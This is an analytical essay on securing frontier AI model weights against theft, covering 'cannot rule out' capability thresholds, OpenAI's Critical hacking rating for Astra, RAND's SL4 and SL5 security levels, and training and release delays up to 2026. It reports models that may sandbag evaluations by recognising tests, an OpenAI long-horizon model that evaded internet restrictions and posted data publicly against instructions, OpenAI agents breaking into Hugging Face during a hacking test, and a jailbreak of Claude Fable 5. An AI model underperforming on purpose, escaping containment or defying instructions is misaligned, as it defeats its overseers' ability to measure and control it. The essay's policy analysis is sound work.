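Tests are often inconclusive, so a policy needs to specify what happens when they are. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic treated a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise. The company expected there might be a substantial period when it could not show that models were close to a threshold but still could not rule out the danger.

Whether this is a good rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. After a false alarm, a developer delays a harmless model, loses revenue and perhaps some of its lead, and moves staff away from other safety work. If it instead fails to predict that a model will be dangerous, it trains the model and keeps it behind security that is too weak. This does harm only if someone exploits the weak security. But a developer can't undo a theft, whereas it can resume a run that it paused unnecessarily.

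Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, q the extra chance of theft because the developer didn't act, H the harm if a dangerous model is stolen, and D the cost of delay. Acting is worthwhile if

p × q × H > D.

With the illustrative hazards used earlier, 3 per cent a month under weak security and 0.5 per cent under strong, weak security adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of theft over six months. If the harm would be 400 times as bad as the delay, the developer should act whenever p is above about 1.8 per cent. At that level, the rule would still be right even though more than 98 in 100 alarms would be false. A false alarm alone is therefore not evidence that the developer set the standard too low.

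But the harm from a false alarm varies a great deal. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold, it could activate ASL-3 protections that were nearly ready, so a false alarm would have set it back fairly little. If the next level of security doesn't exist, a rule that treats a model as past the threshold whenever the developer cannot rule it out means stopping work, perhaps for a long time. The rule also covers more and more models as the tests get too easy for them. A developer that followed it strictly could spend years under restrictions meant for dangers its models didn't pose. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision to abandon the rule in 2026, though a developer could also respond by building harder tests.

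The phrase also doesn't specify a probability. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so a company that uses the phrase is deciding privately how much doubt is too much. Two companies could use the same words and stop at very different points.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

A developer may not learn that a model could be dangerous until the model already exists, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, based on expert assessments and tests "over the past few days". A thief could have stolen the weights before the company knew how dangerous they might be. OpenAI then tightened its security and paused some of its work on Astra.

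In its public explanations of the finding, on 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not mention forecasting it before the run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had listed forecasting among the company's processes for dealing with catastrophic risks, and staff may have made a forecast privately. The company did have a coarser warning, about six months ahead, that a later model might reach the next threshold, because in February it had released the first model it treated as High in hacking.

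OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, still described the company's evidence as preliminary. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 26 days after first concluding that it could not rule it out. Waiting for confirmation before acting would have left the model under its old security for those 26 days, so the "cannot rule out" standard was useful here.

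OpenAI described several pieces of evidence on 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra took control of the software much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text in doing so. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

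In tests led by experts, Astra also built a complete attack on a well-defended browser. Opening a web page was enough for the attack to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. Astra combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it's less clear that it meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. The definition requires either success against many well-defended systems without human intervention or new kinds of attack carried out with only a general goal as instruction. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, in expert-led assessments. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that average success on one set of hacking scenarios rose from 27 to 59 per cent and that Astra found and exploited several previously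 unknown flaws. But on Irregular's tests against real systems, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category.

OpenAI may have had further evidence that it didn't publish. If it had none, it rated the model higher than the evidence required. It was right to err in that direction, because rating a model too low could mean guarding a Critical model as if it were only High.

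### Models that recognise tests

A model might detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse. Checkpoint tests and safety margins would then both fail, because the model's scores would stay low even after it crossed the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic raised this possibility for models more advanced than those it had then. In February 2026 it declined to guarantee that it could always argue its models would not sabotage its work, since AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic sees its own models closely, but neither warning includes an estimate of how often a model has hidden a dangerous skill.

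One of OpenAI's tests of Astra shows the difficulty, although it measured the model's conduct rather than its skill. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better behaved, which may be true, but a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero.

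Whether a model knows it is being tested matters much less when it scores well. Astra could not have faked finding unknown flaws in a browser, so its Critical rating would stand even if it knew that every task was a test. A low score is harder to trust, because the model may be hiding a skill. A developer can check by training a copy of the model directly on the dangerous tasks, which should make a skill harder to hide and would also show roughly what a thief could get out of the weights. This takes more time and requires a model that already exists, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start the training run.

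## How long the required security takes to build and how it is checked

An early warning that a model will be dangerous helps only if it leaves enough time to secure the model. A developer with six months' notice and two years of security work to do must still wait or accept the risk. Much of this work is slow however much the developer spends, because it has to put up buildings, wait for redesigned chips and vet its staff.

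### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL3, staff should work with a model's weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. SL4 has to withstand state hackers who may know of many unfixed software flaws, so RAND recommends using specialised hardware to enforce security rules at the most critical points, instead of relying on ordinary software and general-purpose machines. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users.

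| Area | What SL4 adds | What SL5 adds | Likely cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Specialised hardware at every external interface; enforced time for review | Supervision of everyone with access | Slower experiments on the weights themselves |
| Outbound data | Hardware limits on the rate of output | A completely isolated network, except for production use | Slower transfers; harder training across several sites |
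| Computing | Confidential computing, where available | Formal verification of key hardware; response times that reveal nothing | Dependence on new chips; slower responses |
| Staff | Occasional integrity tests; a stronger insider-threat programme | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | Slower hiring; less sharing of ideas |
| Suppliers | Audited hardware; only approved applications | Products made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | Fewer tools and longer waits for new ones |
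| Sites | More guards; no unauthorised devices | Still more guards; routine inspection of devices | Less remote work |

The last column is an inference from the measures, since RAND puts no figures on them.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access to them to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Good interfaces make this dispute less important, because scientists can use them to run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

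The experts also disagreed about limits on outbound data. Some thought the limits would barely interfere with legitimate work, and others thought they would do severe damage without stopping a thief. On a rough calculation, both could be right about different uses. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the whole file would take about 231 days, and an intruder who used only a tenth of the limit to avoid notice would need more than six years. At about four bytes per token, the same limit allows some 25,000 tokens a second, which may be plenty for a research team but is far too little for a service with millions of customers. If the developer raised the limit a hundredfold to serve them, a thief could copy the file in just over two days.

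Weights are hardest to protect while a chip is using them, because the chip has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it was valuable, though it wasn't ready for production. It still had gaps two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor instead of the AI chip itself, and that commercial products don't cover physical attacks. The chip maker has to add the missing features before it sends the design to the factory, so a developer must request them years ahead.

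Stricter rules for staff would probably change researchers' daily work the most. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level could enter a secure area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Every terminal on the isolated network would have to be inside such an area, so these rules would affect researchers as well as technicians.

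In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned against simply copying government practice. She thought official security clearances were too slow for AI companies, where many technical staff are not American citizens, and that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The 2026 draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links.

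How much these security measures would slow research is still unclear. RAND says only that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. Anthropic gave no figure when it reported on its prototype isolated environments in October 2026. Over two years, a developer would lose about two and a half months of progress to a 10 per cent slowdown and a year to a 50 per cent slowdown.

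### Designs and timetables for SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. This judgement was mainly about engineering. RAND left out measures that needed novel research, but someone still had to develop several of the products on its list.

The *SL5 Standard* is the most detailed public attempt to plan that work. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart co-leads, published version 0.1 in March 2026. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but their involvement does not commit either company to build anything.

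The design has two nested zones. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where machines could run only code that staff had tested and signed in advance, so nobody could write and run code interactively. A wider network around the enclaves, also cut off from the internet, would let researchers and AI models try out new code in confined environments. Moving large amounts of data between enclaves would mean carrying encrypted disks. Developers that train one model across several sites might find this unworkable, although the authors speculate that some training could work with one exchange of disks a day.

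Thiergart and colleagues leave three large problems open:

- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government powers.
- Encrypted links between distant sites may not withstand a state.
- Nobody can reliably detect hostile material hidden in training data.

The third problem is that a model's training data has to come from outside the isolated network, which weakens the isolation. An attacker who can't reach the network might still plant data that makes the model sabotage research or leak information. According to the draft, the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a developer could follow all of it and still fall short of SL5.

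Estimates of the total time vary. A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says the United States is years away from being able to protect these systems against hostile states, even if national security depended on it tomorrow. It calls for a government-led sprint of two to three years and for secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The sprint proposal and the task force target describe what a determined effort could achieve, so they are probably optimistic as forecasts.

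IFP also suggests starting with small secure facilities that could run models but not train them. These could serve as emergency shelters for models that turned out to be dangerous after training. A developer whose forecast had failed could move the weights there instead of deleting them, though this would help only if nobody had already copied them.

These dates look late compared with developers' own expectations for AI progress. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027, and SL5 might come one to three years after early 2027. Anthropic is describing a possibility, and its date may be too early, but a developer that took it seriously would have to expect either a long wait or a period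 of weak protection.

### Where developers stood in 2026

The main public estimate for 2026 is still that of *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which rates the companies at roughly SL3 based on company documents and reported lapses such as the contractor incident. Those lapses are good evidence that the companies' security was imperfect, but they don't show which level it had reached, because a company at SL2 or SL4 could also mishandle a contractor's account.

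According to the essay, Anthropic uses one control that RAND lists for SL4, allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits outbound data, but it enforces the limit through its network rather than through hardware, as SL4 calls for. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, though it has published less about them.

Thiergart's informal estimate from a year earlier was slightly lower. The difference could reflect a year of progress or just two people judging differently. Neither estimate is based on a published inspection.

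Having a few SL4 controls does not put a company at SL4. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack cannot make up for weak protection against another, so a developer with excellent network security and poor vetting is only as secure as its vetting. By that standard, no public evidence supports placing any frontier developer at SL4 overall. Estimates for the leading American companies also do not apply to the whole industry. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier models from China have open weights and no protection.

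### An illustrative timetable

Let L be the number of months that the security work takes, and s the number of months before the threshold at which the developer starts it. If the developer refuses to cross the threshold without the security, it must wait

W = L − s

months, or not at all if s is at least as large as L. A programme that needs 24 months and begins 12 months before the threshold therefore leads to a 12-month wait.

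Rivals may keep improving while a developer waits. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Suppose this rate applies to task length, the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model can usually manage. Rivals' task length would then grow by a factor of 2^(W/4) during a wait of W months. Over 12 months it would grow eightfold, for example from ten hours to 80.

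| Work starts | Wait | Rivals' growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the threshold | None | None | None |
| 18 months before | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months before | 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| At the threshold | 24 months | 64 times | 8 times |

These figures depend heavily on the forecast. If the developer starts building the security 12 months before it expects to reach the threshold, but the model would get there six months early, the wait becomes 18 months, and the length of the tasks rivals' models can do grows almost 23-fold. The growth rate may not hold for that long, and a model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as useful or dangerous. The developer could also keep improving less dangerous models while it waited.

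Given this timetable, a developer has good reason to start early, because every month of preparation before the threshold saves a month of waiting after it. The work costs money even if the dangerous model is never built, but the developer can prepare buildings and chips without yet imposing the most disruptive rules on its researchers.

Meeting the SL5 Task Force's aim of switching on security within six months would also make forecasting easier, because a developer that had finished the slow work would need to foresee a threshold only six months ahead, instead of 24. That would still be difficult, since even OpenAI's coarse warning about Astra came only about six months ahead.

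### How to check that the security works

Most public information about weight security comes from developers. A developer knows its systems best, but it has a commercial interest in declaring them adequate. It may also be honestly mistaken, as Anthropic was during the eleven-month gap in its weapons filters. Anthropic says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

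An outside audit removes some of the conflict of interest. It works best if the auditor has a definite list to check, and RAND ties several of its levels to existing American standards. SL4, for example, includes compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding set of rules for cloud services that handle government data. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an addition to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. But their draft has the company's chief security officer or site manager accredit a secure facility, so a developer could follow it and still be approving its own site.

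Auditors can confirm that a security control exists more easily than they can confirm that it would stop a state attacker, and they can't safely publish much of what they find. Anthropic's current policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, with little or nothing redacted. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trial reviews. These experts would check the company's reasoning about risk rather than inspect its servers.

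Simulated attacks are a more direct test. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code and permission to test what an insider could do. For SL4, it adds repeated attempts, both manual and automated, to get the weights out. IFP wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to run simulated attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, because commercial testers can't reproduce the methods of the best state hackers.

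A successful simulated attack proves that the security has a flaw, but a few failed attacks do little to show that it has none. Suppose a team makes four independent attempts in a year and all of them fail. At 95 per cent confidence, the team's chance of success could still be as high as about 53 per cent per attempt. After three years of quarterly failures, the upper limit is still about 22 per cent. In practice, the developer would fix flaws between attempts, and the testers would learn far more from each attempt than whether it succeeded. Even so, a record of failed attacks by commercial testers is weak evidence that the developer could keep out an intelligence service.

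The lack of a detected theft is even weaker evidence, because a skilled thief leaves few traces. RAND cites an earlier study of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. After an exploit developer found one, a median of five years passed before an outsider discovered the same flaw. Attackers who know of such flaws may be able to use them repeatedly without anyone knowing what to look for.

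The value of a clean record depends on the chance of noticing a theft. Let t be the probability of theft before looking at the record, and d the probability that the developer would have noticed one. If it has noticed nothing, the probability of theft is

t(1 − d) / (1 − td).

If there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has been stolen, and the developer would detect 30 per cent of thefts, then detecting none lowers that chance only to about 15 per cent. If the developer would detect 90 per cent of thefts, it falls to about 2 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but a developer can estimate its detection rate by staging thefts and counting how many its staff notice. The estimate would apply only to thieves no stealthier than the testers.

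Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the prototype runs on real traffic, and related checks have caught one harmless fault. The prototype should help reveal whether someone has replaced or altered a model, but it can't reveal theft, since copying the weights leaves the original unchanged.

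### AI attackers and AI defenders

As attackers improve, a developer's RAND level can fall while its defences stay the same. If AI lets a criminal gang work as skilfully as a state agency did in 2024, measures that were once enough for SL3 may no longer stop the gang. Likewise, a developer that spends 24 months building SL4 to a 2024 design may finish with security below SL4.

Attackers are already working faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. IFP expects attackers to benefit from new tools first because they can use them at once, while defenders often have to evaluate them, get approval and install them across critical systems.

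The required security might rise quickly as AI helps attackers, as a simple model shows. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each layer of defence, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through SL4's four layers is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. If AI doubles the chance per layer to 60 per cent, the chance of getting through all four rises to 13 per cent. Even with SL5's eight layers, it would be about 1.7 per cent, twice what it was with four layers before. Real layers are rarely independent, so the true figures would be worse. A cap on outbound data holds up better because a thief cannot send more data through a connection than the hardware allows, although an insider might still carry a disk out of the building.

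Defenders have AI too, and a frontier developer can use its newest model before almost anyone else. This should help most with software. IFP notes that leading AI developers may depend on codebases of up to billions of lines, far more than people can inspect by hand. The programme built around Mythos Preview has already found thousands of flaws in critical software. Anthropic also built an automated system to attack its own biological weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the human contest took weeks or months. Those filters guard against misuse by customers, so the result is only indirect evidence that AI can speed up tests of weight security.

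AI would do less to speed up building shielded rooms or making new chips. Suppose a 24-month programme has 12 months of construction followed by 12 months of software work. AI that did the software work four times as fast would shorten the programme to 15 months, and cut the wait in the earlier timetable from 12 months to three. But if construction took 24 months and the software work ran alongside it, faster software work would save no time. Developers should therefore start with the buildings, chips and staff vetting, and can leave some of the software until better AI is available.

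Using AI for defence also creates new risks. An AI system that repairs the security software needs deep access to it, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that hostile data could corrupt such a system's work. The model that would be best at finding flaws in a developer's security may also be the one the developer has decided not to train yet, which would leave it with its existing models and whatever its rivals sell.

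## Delays for security before July 2026

Since the strongest weight security takes years to build, a developer that followed the strict principle would probably have had to stop training at some point. AI companies have announced several delays for safety or security, but not all of them are evidence that a company would stop training because its weights might be stolen. Four questions help in judging each one:

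1. Did training stop, or did the company only hold back the release or use of a model it had already trained?
2. Was the concern theft of the weights, a failure of containment, misuse by customers, or something else?
3. Did a rule written in advance require the delay?
4. How long did it last, and what did it cost?

Rules matter because a voluntary delay depends on who is in charge at the time. It also matters how much a delay would set the company back, since a company that accepts a small loss might refuse a large one.

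### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did not release it. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) says the company was concerned about malicious use, such as fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI first released a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that this left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

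OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 and delayed only its release. A thief could have defeated the plan by publishing the full version, but OpenAI did not give theft as a concern. In May 2019 it shared the two largest versions with outside partners, which probably created more copies to steal. OpenAI had no rule requiring the delay. Its charter had only predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and the company called the decision an experiment.

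OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after a nine-month delay and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay no longer kept the capability from anyone determined to have it. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, had reproduced GPT-2 in August, and that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done so.

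Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for a different reason. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thought that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, while the world had probably "gained a few months".

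If he is right, this was a costly delay that no rule required. But nobody can know whether Anthropic would have led the market, and the story reflects well on the company. The delay is also poor evidence of restraint in training. In the same 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that safety research requires large models, so it saw building them as part of its purpose. At the time, it was still planning public commitments about when it would develop more capable models, and it published its first scaling policy six months later.

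### OpenAI's open-weight model

A launch delay doesn't usually protect weights, but it can when the developer intends to publish them. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as Gizmodo (2025) reported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he gave no new date. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned date.

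The concern was what people might do with a model they could download and alter. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) by training the model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in breaking into practice systems.

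The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. Infosecurity Magazine quotes one of the researchers as saying that the altered model was marginally better at biology than other open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

Altman's announcement mentioned no rule that required the delay, although the researchers did compare the results with OpenAI's thresholds.

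### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of the principle, because a hostile state would have wanted it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic feared that attackers would use this ability if it released the model widely.

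By then the weights had existed for at least six weeks. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread use inside the company. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems, and did not address theft. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic had also saved snapshots of the model during training and made a version without safeguards for testing, so a thief would have had several versions to target. Anthropic's account of the release decision mentions no pause in training.

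Restricting access did little to shorten the period in which a thief could profit from the weights. That period began by 24 February and lasted until about August, when Z.ai published the similarly capable GLM-5.3. If the risk of theft is 3 per cent a month, an illustrative figure, the chance of theft over those six months is about 16 per cent. About 4 percentage points of that come from the time before Anthropic announced the model.

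The restriction may have reduced the risk slightly, since a model with fewer users can run on fewer machines, but every intelligence service learned from the announcement what the model could do.

Anthropic therefore met only the loosest version of the principle, which restricts a model's release but not its training. Under the strictest version, it would have had to foresee Mythos Preview's hacking ability and wait to train the model until the company's security could stop an attack by a state. Under the intermediate version, it could have trained Mythos Preview but would have had to hold back any more capable successor until its security caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it considered better at hacking than any other model, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. There is no public evidence that its security had reached SL4 by then.

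No rule required Anthropic to restrict the release. In a footnote, the company says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has thresholds for weapons, automated research and sabotage, but none for hacking, so the hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model did not by itself require any protection for the weights. The weights did have security controls, because Anthropic applied protections at least as strong as ASL-3 because of the model's knowledge of biology.

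Anthropic deserves credit for doing more than its policy required. But the policy has no security requirement for the most dangerous thing a model can do, so it is a poor guide to how well the company should guard that model.

Anthropic also had to judge whether the model could dramatically accelerate AI research, since that ability can trigger its remaining promises to delay. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI doing the research. Anthropic's new policy did not require a delay because of these doubts alone. Under the policy it replaced on 24 February, the same day staff began using the model, failing to rule out this ability would have called for at least ASL-4 security. There is no evidence that Anthropic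 changed the policy to avoid this requirement, and it might have been able to rule the ability out.

There is a good argument for having trained Mythos Preview anyway, because it gave partners in Project Glasswing a head start. They could find flaws in critical software and start repairing them before GLM-5.3 was available to attackers. But if a state had stolen the weights in the spring, it could have looked for the same flaws while most of them were still open. Training the model first and sharing it with defenders therefore relied on nobody stealing it in the meantime. The risk may have been worth taking, but Anthropic published no estimate of how likely theft was.

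Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Mythos Preview was still not on general release. They described a different approach in China, where the government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had released recent models with weaker offensive hacking skills. One way to weaken these skills is to remove material about attacks from the training data, though the founder of a Chinese AI safety firm told them that no method is perfect.

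Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. It could have done this before training or by weakening the finished model. Limiting an ability before training leaves a thief less to steal, so it is closer to the principle of not training models beyond what a developer can secure than building the ability and restricting access to it. If a developer instead weakens a finished model just before release, the more dangerous original may still be on its servers.

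### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

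The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

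If these tests are right, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have had concerns it did not disclose. Still, on the available evidence, the government was worried about misuse by customers. Restricting foreign employees might also reduce the risk of theft by insiders, but in its accounts Anthropic mentions no order to secure the weights better or to stop training.

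Withdrawing Fable 5 would have been a poor defence against theft because it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. The two differ mainly in their safeguards, which would not have constrained someone who stole the model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, ending a 19-day suspension. In that time, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so users were still somewhat inconvenienced after the suspension ended.

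No published standard had specified what kind of jailbreak would lead to a withdrawal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. Such a scale could make later suspensions more predictable, but it would not measure the danger of stolen weights, which attackers can misuse without a jailbreak.

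### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI stopped using one of its models internally because of a containment failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, which was built to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. During limited use by staff, the model took actions that OpenAI had not expected from its tests, including getting round restrictions meant to keep it off the internet.

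OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that watches a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account. OpenAI did not say when the pause began, so its length is unknown. It also cited no rule requiring the pause.

OpenAI's account doesn't describe a halt to training. The company trained the model further to remember instructions better during long tasks. This was a sensible response to bad behavior, but if the worry had been theft, more training would have left the weights just as exposed and perhaps more valuable.

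One of the failures did give outsiders a research method, without anyone having to break in. The model had results from a public contest in training small language models, and OpenAI had told it to post them only on the company's internal messaging system. The model also posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen a new training method in it, which they used in their own entries. The method was for a small contest, so the leak probably did no harm.

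### No known training pause over weight theft

The table compares the six delays.

| Case | What the developer held back | Main concern | Rule written in advance | Length and known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Release of the full model | Misuse | None | Nine months |
| First Claude (2022) | Release | An arms race between developers | None | Up to about a year; perhaps the lead in consumer AI |
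| OpenAI's open-weight model (2025) | Publication of the weights | Misuse | None cited | About three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | General release | Misuse for hacking | None | More than seven months |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | All customer access | Misuse, as far as is known | None published; a government order | 19 days; more harmless requests blocked afterwards |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model (2026) | Internal use | Containment | None cited | Length not stated |

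No developer's account of these delays describes a training run that stopped because the company could not protect the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which reviews security lapses at leading developers up to spring 2026, doesn't mention one either. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it launched a model in May 2025, and the activation did not stop a training run.

A developer may have paused training for security and kept it secret, because announcing the pause would have alerted thieves that its weights were poorly protected. It might also have delayed the start of a run to finish security work, and outsiders would have seen only a later launch. But a company that had given up months of training for security would also have had a good reason to announce it, because the lost time would show that it took theft seriously. The public silence is therefore some evidence that no developer paused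 for long, but only weak evidence against short pauses.

The principle applies only once a model is dangerous to possess, so a developer that never paused did not necessarily violate it. GPT-2 and the first Claude were almost certainly not that dangerous, and OpenAI decided it could tolerate anyone having gpt-oss. Mythos Preview is the first model in the table for which the principle might well have required a training pause, and Anthropic finished training it.

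## The pauses of July to October 2026

The delays before July 2026 held back releases or internal use. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training, and in November Anthropic postponed its next large run. Companies can be vague about why they pause, but what they change before restarting can indicate the reason. A company worried about theft would probably encrypt its weights or move them to an isolated network, while one worried about what its own models might do would be more likely to rebuild the environments in which it trains and tests them.

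### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented this containment failure. If so, customers were using models under tighter control than the ones OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that containment is more important during development because models may not have finished their safety training.

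In response, OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters, the linked machines on which it runs experiments. The halt covered any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI described this as a halt to using its models, but the halt probably also stopped some training, because many RL tasks involve running code.

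OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, mainly to improve containment. It cited no rule that required the pause. It gave no exact dates, but the pause came after the break-in and seems to have ended by 18 August, when the company announced it.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development because of safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also links the changes to the company's findings about Astra. But the halt in the research clusters was clearly a reaction to the break-in.

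Some coverage made the pause sound broader than it was. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described OpenAI as pausing its frontier training efforts. OpenAI mentioned pausing only RL runs, and it continued smaller ones. It did not mention stopping pretraining, which alone can produce weights more valuable than any the company had before.

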